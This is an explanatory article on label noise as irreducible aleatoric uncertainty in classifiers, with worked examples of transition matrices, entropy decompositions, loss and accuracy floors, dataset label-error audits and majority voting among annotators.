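# Label noise as irreducible uncertainty: why more training data does not remove it, and how it is injected for testing

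## Noisy labels and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as X-rays into healthy and diseased, or messages into spam and not spam. Most classifiers learn from a training set, a large collection of inputs that are each labeled with a class. The labels come from hired annotators, search queries or other programs, and some of them are wrong. Label noise is any process that makes an example's label in the dataset differ from its true class. It can lower a classifier's accuracy, and it leaves some uncertainty in any prediction of a noisy label, however well the classifier has learned the task.

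Suppose a training set holds photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, cats, ships and trucks, and someone changes 30% of the labels at random, each to one of the nine other classes with equal probability. A photograph of a dog still has "dog" as its true class, but its observed label, the one in the dataset, may now be "ship". The training algorithm receives only the observed label. The flip rate (ρ) is the probability that an observed label differs from the true class, which is 0.3 here.

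Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class. Training on noisy labels moves these probabilities toward the conditional distribution of labels given the input, P(ỹ | x), where x is the photograph and ỹ the observed label. Loosely, this is the share of each label among photographs that look like x. For a clear picture of a dog in the example, the probability is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3/9, or about 0.033, for each of the other nine classes. A model that had learned everything about these labels would output those ten numbers.

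### Three families of noise

A transition matrix (T) describes label noise. It has a row for each true class and a column for each observed label. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j, so every row sums to one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) uses the matrix to distinguish three families of noise.

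Symmetric noise, as in the ten-class example, is the simplest kind. Every wrong class is equally likely, so with K classes the matrix has 1 − ρ on the diagonal and ρ/(K − 1) everywhere else.

With class-dependent noise, the probabilities depend on the true class and on nothing else about the example. Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, a set of lecture slides, gives a matrix for five classes:

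| True class | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "dock" | "rock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| car | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under Gala's matrix, four in ten docks are labeled "rock", while rocks are always labeled correctly. If the five classes are equally common, the overall flip rate is 0.2, the same as for symmetric noise with 0.8 along the diagonal. But under symmetric noise any given label is right four times in five, whereas under Gala's matrix the label "rock" is right only two times in three, because so many docks are given that label.

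Instance-dependent noise varies between examples of the same class, so a single matrix can't describe it. The probability of a label ỹ depends on the input x as well as the true class y: P(ỹ | x, y). Islam and colleagues illustrate this by gradually lowering the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ears fade and little more than a silhouette remains. Someone could mistake that image for a black cat, but not a sharp photograph of the same dog. Gala also gives statisticians' names for the three families of noise: noisy completely at random, noisy at random, and noisy not at random.

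Photographs can be ambiguous before anyone touches the labels, and the noise then comes on top. As long as the flips depend only on the true class, the two combine as

P(ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ P(y = i | x) · Tᵢⱼ

A blurred picture might be equally likely to show a cat or a dog. After the random label flips in the ten-class example, "cat" and "dog" each have probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.033, or about 0.367, and each of the other eight labels has probability 0.033.

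### Entropy

To compare such distributions, researchers usually reduce each to a single number, its entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K nats, when all K classes are equally likely.

With two classes and a flip rate of 0.2, a clear example gets the right label with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats, against a maximum of ln 2 = 0.69. So when a fifth of the labels are wrong, the uncertainty about the next label is most of the way to that of a coin toss. In the ten-class example, where the flip rate is 0.3, a clear photograph has an entropy of 1.27 nats out of a possible 2.30. The same flip rate with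 two classes would give only 0.61 nats, because a wrong label could be only one class rather than any of nine. For the blurred cat or dog, the flips raise the entropy from 0.69 to 1.64 nats.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the distinction with two questions that have the same pair of answers. The first is whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails, and even the best model of the toss gives only probabilities. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about this, but can look up the answer in a dictionary.

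Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that more training data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more training data can reduce it. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the two statistically. When the outcome is a class, aleatoric uncertainty exists wherever the true conditional distribution has an entropy above zero, and all remaining uncertainty in a prediction is epistemic.

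In the ten-class example, the 1.27 nats of uncertainty about the label of a clear dog photograph are aleatoric. A model trained on only two hundred photographs also has epistemic uncertainty, because the sample is too small to establish which pixel patterns go with dogs, or whether 3% or 10% of dog photographs are labeled "ship".

Hüllermeier and Waegeman further divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty concerns how close the trained model comes to the best one its design allows, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Model uncertainty concerns whether the design allows a good enough model at all. For example, if a curve separates two classes, a straight-line boundary between them will stay wrong with any amount of data. Deep learning researchers tend to set model uncertainty aside. Gruber and colleagues observe that these researchers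 implicitly assume a large neural network can represent the truth, so only its parameters need to be found.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. According to Gruber and colleagues, the terms first described two ideas of probability current between Pascal and Laplace: the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief. Stephen Hora (1996) and Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen (2009) applied them to uncertainty in modelling. Machine learning researchers adopted them from about 2014.

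Label noise is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty because more labels from the same source would be wrong just as often. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists incorrect labels as a source of "data uncertainty", a common synonym for aleatoric uncertainty. However, the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed.

### How researchers estimate the two parts

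A single trained network gives a single distribution, say 70% dog and 30% cat. Those two numbers could reflect thousands of similar photographs of which 30% carried the label "cat", or they could be a poor guess about a kind of picture the training set hardly contains. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at many models that all fit the training data reasonably well and check whether their predictions match. In Bayesian terms the prediction is an average over all possible settings θ of the network's weights, in which each setting counts according to its probability given the training data D:

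P(ỹ | x, D) = ∫ P(ỹ | x, θ) · P(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners sample M models and average over them.

The most direct way to obtain them is to train an ensemble, which means training the same network several times from different random starting weights. Ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members because each one requires a full training run, according to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Dropout requires less computation. This training technique switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, and if it stays on at test time, every pass over the same photograph uses a slightly different network. For example, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty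 Disentanglement*, compared ensembles of ten networks with 50 such passes through one. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight (or for those in some of its layers), from which one can draw as many sets of weights as computing resources allow.

The entropy decomposition then splits the uncertainty of the M sampled models. With pₘ for the prediction of model m and p̄ for the average prediction,

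H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder estimates the epistemic uncertainty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so the remainder is large when the individual predictions are far from their average. The remainder approximates mutual information, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label from finding out which model is right.

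Let ten models judge whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If all ten give 70% dog and 30% cat, the average prediction is also 70/30, with an entropy of 0.61 nats. Each model on its own has the same entropy, so the whole 0.61 is aleatoric and nothing remains for the epistemic term. Now let seven models give "dog" with full certainty and three give "cat" with full certainty. The average is still 70/30 and the total still 0.61, but each model on its own has an entropy of zero, and the whole amount is epistemic. A mixed case falls between them:

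| Probability of "dog" in the ten models | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in all ten | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.9 in five, 0.5 in five | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1 in seven, 0 in three | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

Both terms describe the sampled models, which may be far from the truth. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. They consider a learner that knows nothing about a two-class problem, usually represented by models whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, but the formula assigns only 0.19 to the epistemic term, although one would expect such ignorance to give the highest possible epistemic estimate. The remaining 0.50 goes to the aleatoric term, and a perfectly known flip rate of 0.2 would produce the same value. The aleatoric figure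 alone therefore cannot distinguish well-understood noise from ignorance.

The total also cannot exceed ln K, and neither term can be negative. So, as de Jong and colleagues stress, the epistemic term must be zero when a sample of models puts the aleatoric term at its maximum.

An alternative is to separate the two kinds of uncertainty using the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. Across several sampled models, the average of the predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means represents epistemic uncertainty. To report either as an entropy, one can pass random draws with that variance through softmax and compute the entropy of the resulting probabilities.

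### How common wrong labels are

The most thorough recent count of label errors covers ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has been the standard test of image classifiers since 2012. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators re-annotated all 50,000 images in the validation set, with suggestions from several AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and for those the count is lenient, accepting the original label if it names any of the classes shown.

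Even a careful count of wrong labels depends on who checks them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) puts the share at 11.1%, leaving out the 2% of images about which the new annotators were unsure. ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same images, puts it at 15.7%, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. The flip rate of a real dataset is therefore an estimate, uncertain here by several percentage points.

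Label error rates also differ widely between datasets. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is the nearest real counterpart to the ten-class example. Guo finds only 0.8% of its test labels wrong, meaning that the most common choice among about 50 human votes was a different class. In a collection of skin photographs that Gala cites, a dermatologist judged 3.4% of a sample of 504 to be plainly mislabelled, but only 69% to show the labelled condition clearly. A flip rate of 0.3 is therefore far above the error rates these audits found. However, all the audits except the skin one covered test images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training labels.

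The errors also don't look like random flips. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it, and such confusions are much more common in some classes and pictures than in others. In addition, 3.8% of the validation images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, so no transition matrix between those classes can describe their errors. These images account for nearly a third of all the wrong labels.

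## Why more data does not remove the noise: the argument premise by premise

Valdenegro-Toro explains irreducible noise with a ruler. Measuring a table twice gives two slightly different lengths, and after a thousand measurements the next one will still be off by about as much as the others. The average may come close to the true length, but only under certain assumptions about the errors. Similarly, a large dataset can be used to determine how often labels are wrong, but not whether the next label will be wrong.

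This conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model predicts the observed label, and the process that produced the training labels also produces the labels at test time.
2. Each flip is random and independent of the others, and nothing in the model's input reveals it.
3. The model can represent the distribution of noisy labels, and the test input lies where there is training data.
4. As data accumulates, training brings the model to that distribution.

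If all four premises hold, epistemic uncertainty approaches zero as the training set grows, and total uncertainty approaches the entropy of the noisy label.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for several different quantities. These include the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the evaluation outcomes, and the entropy that a model's prediction would have after unlimited training. These three agree under the premises here, because premise 1 equates the training labels with the test labels, and premises 3 and 4 make the model's prediction match both.

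### The distribution of noisy labels

With two classes, a photograph can carry the label "dog" for two reasons. Either it shows a dog and kept its label, or it shows a cat and someone flipped the label. If p is the probability that the photograph shows a dog, then

P(ỹ = dog | x) = (1 − ρ) · p + ρ · (1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · p

At a flip rate of ρ = 0.2, the noisy probability is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the clean probability. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the noisy probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so no photograph has a certain label. At a flip rate of 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ρ that multiplies p is zero, so the labels carry no information about the photographs.

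With K classes, the earlier formula for combining ambiguity with label flips becomes, in matrix form,

p̃ = Tᵀp

where p and p̃ list the clean and noisy probabilities of the classes, and Tᵀ is the transition matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. For symmetric noise, Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give a simpler form:

p̃ₖ = (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · pₖ + ρ/(K − 1)

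In the ten-class example with a flip rate of 0.3, every clean probability shrinks by a third, and each class then gains 1/30.

Olmin and Lindsten also prove that symmetric noise raises the average entropy of the labels, even if the flip rate varies from one input to the next. Class-dependent noise can lower it, making the labels easier to predict even though they are less accurate. For example, if a blurred picture is equally likely to show a dock or a rock, the entropy of its true class is 0.69 nats. Under Gala's matrix, its label is "rock" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the entropy drops to 0.61 nats.

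### The floors on log loss and accuracy

Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that turned up. If the labels follow p̃ and the model predicts q, the average log loss is

−Σ p̃ₖ ln qₖ = H(p̃) + KL(p̃ ‖ q)

The KL term is zero when q equals p̃ and positive otherwise. The lowest average loss any model can reach on new labels is therefore the entropy of the noisy label, and a model reaches it only by predicting p̃. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if its unique minimum is at the true distribution. According to *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024), this property makes predictions converge to the distribution that generated the data.

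Accuracy also has a limit, because even the best guess, the most probable label, is wrong with probability 1 − max p̃. For clear photographs under moderate symmetric noise, this probability is the flip rate. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that recognizes every dog and cat will still appear to make mistakes on 20% of the test images.

The limits below assume that every photograph shows its true class clearly and that the classes are equally common:

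| Label noise | Lowest log loss (nats) | Highest accuracy on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, symmetric, ρ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Five classes, Gala's matrix, overall ρ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 80% |
| Five classes, symmetric, ρ = 0.2 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Ten classes, symmetric, ρ = 0.3 | 1.27 | 70% |

At the same flip rate of 0.2, symmetric noise and Gala's matrix give the same limit on accuracy but quite different floors on log loss. Accuracy depends only on how often the most probable label is right, while log loss also depends on how the wrong labels are spread across classes. Gala's matrix concentrates them on a few classes, which makes them more predictable than under symmetric noise.

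### How fast the epistemic part shrinks

In *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Xu and Raginsky (2020) calculate how quickly the best possible learner approaches such a floor. They split the lowest average loss achievable with n training examples into two parts. The first is the loss that would remain even for someone who knew the true parameters of the process that generates the data, which they identify with aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the extra loss from having only the data, not those parameters. They call this the minimum excess risk and identify it with epistemic uncertainty. This split applies to label noise when the outcome to predict is the observed label.

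They prove that the excess never rises as data is added, whatever the loss function. For log loss, the excess equals the mutual information between the parameters and the next label, given the data so far. Under certain smoothness conditions, it falls at least as fast as d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters. This is because n examples give about (d/2) ln n nats of information about the parameters, plus a constant, so one more example adds about d/(2n), and the excess can't be larger than that. For accuracy, their bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(d/n).

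The simplest case has a single parameter. Suppose a dataset contains many nearly identical, clear photographs of a dog, each with the label "dog" or "cat", and the flip rate is 0.2. The learner doesn't know the flip rate. It wants the probability θ that the next photograph of this kind carries the label "dog", and it begins with a uniform prior, which treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n labels, k of them "dog", Bayes' rule gives a distribution over θ proportional to

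θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is a Beta distribution, and its mean, μ = (k + 1)/(n + 2), is the learner's prediction for the next label. If eight of the first ten labels are "dog", the prediction is 9/12, or 0.75.

The entropy decomposition applies here with the Beta distribution in place of an ensemble. The total is the entropy of μ, and the aleatoric part works out to

h(n + 2) − μ · h(k + 1) − (1 − μ) · h(n − k + 1), where h(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

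For the ten labels this is 3.103 − 0.75 × 2.829 − 0.25 × 1.833, or 0.523 nats. The table assumes that exactly 80% of the labels are "dog" at every stage. Because of rounding, the sum of the parts may differ from the total in the last digit.

| Labels seen | Predicted probability of "dog" | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | 1/(2(n + 3)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.69315 | 0.50000 | 0.19315 | 0.16667 |
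| 10 | 0.7500 | 0.56234 | 0.52315 | 0.03918 | 0.03846 |
| 100 | 0.7941 | 0.50845 | 0.50359 | 0.00486 | 0.00485 |
| 10,000 | 0.7999 | 0.50049 | 0.50044 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Limit | 0.8000 | 0.50040 | 0.50040 | 0 | 0 |

After a hundred labels, less than 1% of the remaining uncertainty is epistemic. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) concludes from this pattern that modeling the aleatoric part well matters more as datasets grow.

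The aleatoric column varies even though the noise is constant, because with finite data the average entropy only estimates the floor. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress this point and warn that for deep networks the estimate can be far off. The top row is the case of complete ignorance that Wimmer and colleagues describe, and its 0.5 is close to the floor only by coincidence.

### Why the flip rate cancels

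The last column of the table comes from an approximation by Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*:

epistemic uncertainty ≈ ½ Σₖ Var(pₖ)/μₖ

Here μₖ is the average probability of class k across the sampled models, and Var(pₖ) is the variance of that probability. Toure and Stephens approximate the entropy curve near the average prediction with a parabola. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so each Var(pₖ) is divided by μₖ.

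In the dog example both labels have the same variance, μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3), a standard property of the Beta distribution. The approximation becomes

½ · μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3) · (1/μ + 1/(1 − μ)) = 1/(2(n + 3))

because the bracket equals 1/(μ(1 − μ)). The probability μ cancels, and the flip rate with it. Noisier labels make the estimate of θ less precise, but the entropy curve is also flatter near θ = 0.5, so the same imprecision matters less. With K classes and a uniform prior, the same calculation gives (K − 1)/(2(n + K + 1)). For large n that matches the d/(2n) of Xu and Raginsky, since K probabilities that sum to one have K − 1 free parameters.

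The flip rate also has little influence on the exact value of the epistemic part. After ten labels, that value is 0.035 nats if all the labels are right, 0.039 if two are wrong and 0.040 if five are wrong. The approximation gives 0.038 in all three cases.

A parabola fits badly when the sampled models are far apart, as they are before any data arrives. The approximation then gives 0.167 nats (top row), while the true value is 0.193. The approximation also fails when one label hardly ever occurs. If a hundred labels are all "dog", it is 17% too high, and more "dog" labels don't reduce the error. Toure and Stephens check for this by dividing the next term in the expansion by the one they keep. They distrust the approximation when this ratio exceeds 0.3, and here the ratio for "cat" is about 0.64. Small probabilities are common when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes,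 the approximation was 1.17 times the exact value for one kind of Bayesian network and 1.89 times with dropout.

A real classifier also has to learn where one class ends and the next begins. Wimmer and colleagues think it reasonable that epistemic uncertainty rises somewhat with the flip rate, because noise makes the boundaries more complex while the model's capacity stays the same. De Jong and colleagues expect it to stay roughly constant except at extreme flip rates, because the inputs don't change. The dog example supports de Jong and colleagues' view for a single kind of photograph, but it can't settle the disagreement because it has no boundary to learn.

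### If the test labels are clean

Suppose someone corrects every label in the test set but not the training set. For a clear photograph of a dog, the model still predicts "dog" with probability 0.8 and has 0.50 nats of uncertainty, although the true class isn't in doubt. Its average log loss on the clean labels is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Adding training data with the same label noise won't bring this loss down to zero.

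A classifier trained on noisy labels can still be accurate, because the most probable label is still the right one. Olmin and Lindsten prove that symmetric noise does not move the boundaries between predicted classes, as long as the true class remains the most likely label. They also prove that the predicted probabilities no longer match the frequencies of the true classes. In a small demonstration with two classes of points, a network trained with 20% of the labels flipped classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly, compared with 99.2% without noise, but it was visibly less certain.

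*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated genetic sequences. The researchers swapped labels between two of the six classes. With 15% or 30% of those labels swapped, accuracy on a clean test set stayed between 0.87 and 0.95. With half of them swapped, the labels no longer distinguished the two classes, and mean accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.79.

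For a clean test set, the argument therefore puts a lower bound on the uncertainty the model reports, but not on the uncertainty about the true class. Anyone who knows the flip rate ρ can recover the clean probability p from the noisy probability p̃ by solving the two-class formula, which gives p = (p̃ − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point with a coin. Uncertainty about the coin's bias can shrink to zero while the entropy of the record of tosses grows without limit.

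The opposite mismatch, training on clean labels and testing on noisy ones, is worse. The model becomes more certain as it gets more data, so each wrong test label adds a large loss. If it gives the true class a probability of 0.999 and a fifth of the test labels are wrong, its average log loss is 1.38 nats, nearly three times the floor.

### If the flips follow a visible pattern

Suppose a fifth of the dog and cat photographs come from an agency whose logo is visible in the corner. The agency mislabels 60% of its pictures and the other sources mislabel 10%, so the overall flip rate is again 0.2. For a model that ignores the logo, the label uncertainty is still 0.50 nats. For a model that uses the logo, it is 0.67 nats on the agency's pictures and 0.33 on the rest, or 0.39 on average. That average would be zero if the agency got every label wrong and the other sources got every label right.

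More data does reduce uncertainty about the observed label here, but only by teaching the model the agency's mistakes. The agency labeled most of its dogs "cat", so a model that learns the pattern will predict "cat" for them.

The argument still yields a floor for each input, which is the entropy that remains in the label given everything the model receives. The floor can differ between photographs, for instance because annotators disagree more about some than others. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that it can also fall if the model receives additional features. More examples of the same kind do not lower it.

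Invisible flips can also depend on one another. Suppose 10,000 labels come in 100 batches, and the annotator gets each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong. These labels give only as much information about the flip rate as 100 independent labels would. The epistemic uncertainty for a photograph from a new batch is therefore about 0.005 nats, but a learner that assumes independence will calculate 0.00005. If the learner knows which photographs share a batch, it can use a few labels from a batch of clear photographs to tell whether the other labels in that batch are wrong, which removes the uncertainty about them.

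### If the model is too small or the input is far from the data

Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, and the model is so limited that it gives every photograph the same probability. With enough data, that probability converges to 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, 0.19 above the floor. Every member of an ensemble of such models would converge to the same prediction, so the epistemic term would be zero. The entropy decomposition would then count all 0.69 nats as aleatoric, even though a better model would remove 0.19 of them.

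Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that flexible networks can fail in the same way. They trained an ensemble to predict a number from a single input. On one side of the input range, the true curve oscillated rapidly with almost no noise, and on the other it was smooth with a lot of noise. Regularization, which discourages overly complicated fits, made the networks smooth over the oscillations. Because the networks all made much the same error, the ensemble reported low epistemic uncertainty on the oscillating side and attributed the error to noise.

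An ensemble can also underestimate the part of epistemic uncertainty that shows up as disagreement. Its members usually share one dataset, so their disagreement can't reflect how a different sample would have changed the predictions. In a second experiment, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within a single ensemble of ten. The researchers advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty.

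*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies with a proof that if a model's epistemic estimates are calibrated, they can't contain bias. But the two papers define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues compare the prediction for each input with the true probability for that input, while the reply averages over inputs that receive the same prediction. The model that always predicts 0.5 is right on average because half of all labels are "dog", even though the correct probability for each photograph is either 0.8 or 0.2. Calibration in this averaged sense therefore wouldn't reveal the missing 0.19 nats.

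Even a good enough model can lack the right kind of data. In the formula 1/(2(n + 3)), n is the number of labels relevant to the given input, so it is close to zero for a photograph unlike any in the training set, however large that set is. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set with 100 dogs and one cat. The model does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and only more pictures of cats will help. More data therefore reduces epistemic uncertainty only for inputs similar to the ones added.

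### If the network memorizes its training labels

Xu and Raginsky analyze an exact Bayesian average, which is infeasible to compute for a large network. In practice, training adjusts one set of weights to fit the labels, and a large enough network can eventually fit every label, including the wrong ones.

Olmin and Lindsten observed this with a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits. They flipped none, 30% or 50% of the training labels and trained on log loss. Within 500 passes through the data, the network matched nearly all of its training labels at every noise level. With noisy labels, its accuracy on clean test digits declined as training went on. A training loss well below the entropy floor is a sign of memorization, since no model can predict new noisy labels that well.

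The simplest memorizer gives each new photograph the label of the most similar one in the training set. With two classes, clear photographs and a flip rate of 0.2, it matches a new noisy label when the stored and new labels are both right (0.8 × 0.8) or both wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which is 68% of the time. The best possible rate is 80%, and storing more photographs doesn't raise the memorizer's 68%. If it also treats each stored label as certain, it assigns full confidence to every prediction while getting 32% of new labels wrong. The entropy floor still applies to its loss on new labels, but its predictions no longer indicate where that floor is.

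## Irreducible relative to what: features, labelling process and target

The floor of 0.50 nats in the two-class example is specific to predicting a single annotator's label from a clear photograph. It depends on the model's input, how the labels are produced, and what the model has to predict. Adding more examples of the same kind changes none of these, but changing any of them can lower the floor, even with the same number of photographs.

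Suppose a model receives small, slightly blurred copies of photographs. Among photographs whose copies look like a given one, 90% show a dog and 10% a cat. The annotators work from the sharp originals, and each label has a flip rate of 0.2. The table gives the entropy, in nats, that remains for a model that has learned everything about its task:

| What the model predicts | From the blurred copy | From the sharp original |
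|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| The majority label of five annotators | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| The true class | 0.33 | 0 |

Sharper pictures remove all the uncertainty about the true class, but they reduce the uncertainty about a single label by only 0.07 nats, because most of that uncertainty comes from the annotators.

Gala states explicitly that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible as long as the process that generates the data and labels stays the same. Changing that process, by using a less noisy sensor or more careful annotators, can reduce it. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) contrasts sensors with dice, whose randomness nobody can reduce without cheating.

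### The price of more features

In an illustration by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when one measurement describes each example, but separate cleanly with a second measurement. An extra feature can never raise the average floor over all examples, but it can raise the floor for some of them, as the logo did for the agency's photographs.

However, a richer description makes the model harder to fit, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect epistemic uncertainty to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. In the example of nearly identical dog photographs, 10,000 labels left about 0.00005 nats of epistemic uncertainty. If ten yes-or-no features divide those photographs into 1,024 equal groups and the learner treats each group separately, each group has about ten labels, and epistemic uncertainty rises back to about 0.04 nats. If the features are irrelevant to the labels, epistemic uncertainty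 rises without any reduction in aleatoric uncertainty.

Some systems can change their own input. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post, describes a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the conversation so far, but one can equally call it epistemic, because the chatbot can ask for the missing information.

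### Several labels per photograph

The simplest change to the labeling process is to ask more people. Let an odd number n of annotators label a clear photograph of a dog or a cat, each independently wrong with probability ρ, and let the dataset record the majority. The recorded label is wrong if more than half of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · ρᵏ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. For three labels at a flip rate of 0.2, the formula gives 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

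| Labels per photograph | Majority wrong | Entropy of the majority label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.22 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 0.10 |

With ten classes and symmetric noise, collecting three labels works somewhat better, because two annotators who are both wrong rarely choose the same wrong class. With ties broken at random, the recorded label is wrong 7.6% of the time.

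The size of the majority also matters. If dogs and cats are equally common, each vote multiplies the odds for its class by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the chance of error depends only on the winning margin. A 3–0 vote is wrong once in 65 cases. A 2–1 vote, or a 5–4 vote among nine annotators, is wrong one time in five, as often as a single label. It therefore makes sense to collect additional labels for the photographs with close votes.

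These figures assume independent mistakes. Suppose instead that every annotator mislabels the same 10% of the photographs, and that each is independently wrong one time in nine on the rest. Each annotator still has a flip rate of 0.2, but the majority of three is now wrong 13.1% of the time, the majority of five 11.0%, and the majority of nine 10.1%. Adding more annotators cannot bring the error below 10%. If the annotators share all their mistakes, the error stays at 20%.

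Shared mistakes also make annotators look more reliable. The standard measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which Gala defines as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of examples on which they agree and Pₑ the share expected by chance, here 0.5. With independent mistakes, the two annotators agree on 68% of the photographs and kappa is 0.36. When they share half their mistakes, as in the example, it rises to 0.64, and when they share all of them it is 1. The flip rate is 0.2 each time.

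Uncertainty about the flip rate has a similar effect. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another. If a group of annotators has a flip rate that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, any one label is wrong with probability 0.2. But the majority of nine labels is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 2% when the rate is known to be 0.2. This is because one wrong label makes the higher rate more likely, which makes further wrong labels more likely too.

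The labelling task itself often causes people to make the same mistake. According to Gala, ImageNet annotators gave significantly different answers depending on whether they had to pick out all images of one class or choose the right class for one image. Adding more annotators with the same instructions won't correct this. Correcting it requires a different source of labels, such as a domain expert or, for medical images, a biopsy. Gala notes that these sources tend to be expensive or intrusive.

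### Hard cases

If someone labels each photograph by tossing a coin, a model that sees only the photographs has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about every label, and nothing in the photographs can reduce it. Yet each label is already recorded in a file. In the discussion of *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), a reader quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who imagines flipping a coin, peeking at it and covering it up before another person sees it. The uncertainty is aleatory before the flip, but afterwards it is only the other person's ignorance of the result.

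Every test label is like a coin that has been tossed and covered, so its outcome is already fixed. Aleatoric uncertainty about the label means that the model's input contains no information about the outcome beyond the probabilities. A list of the tosses would supply that information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* points out that the full physical state of each coin would too, in principle. Switching the target to the true class doesn't help here, because coin-toss labels contain no information about the true class.

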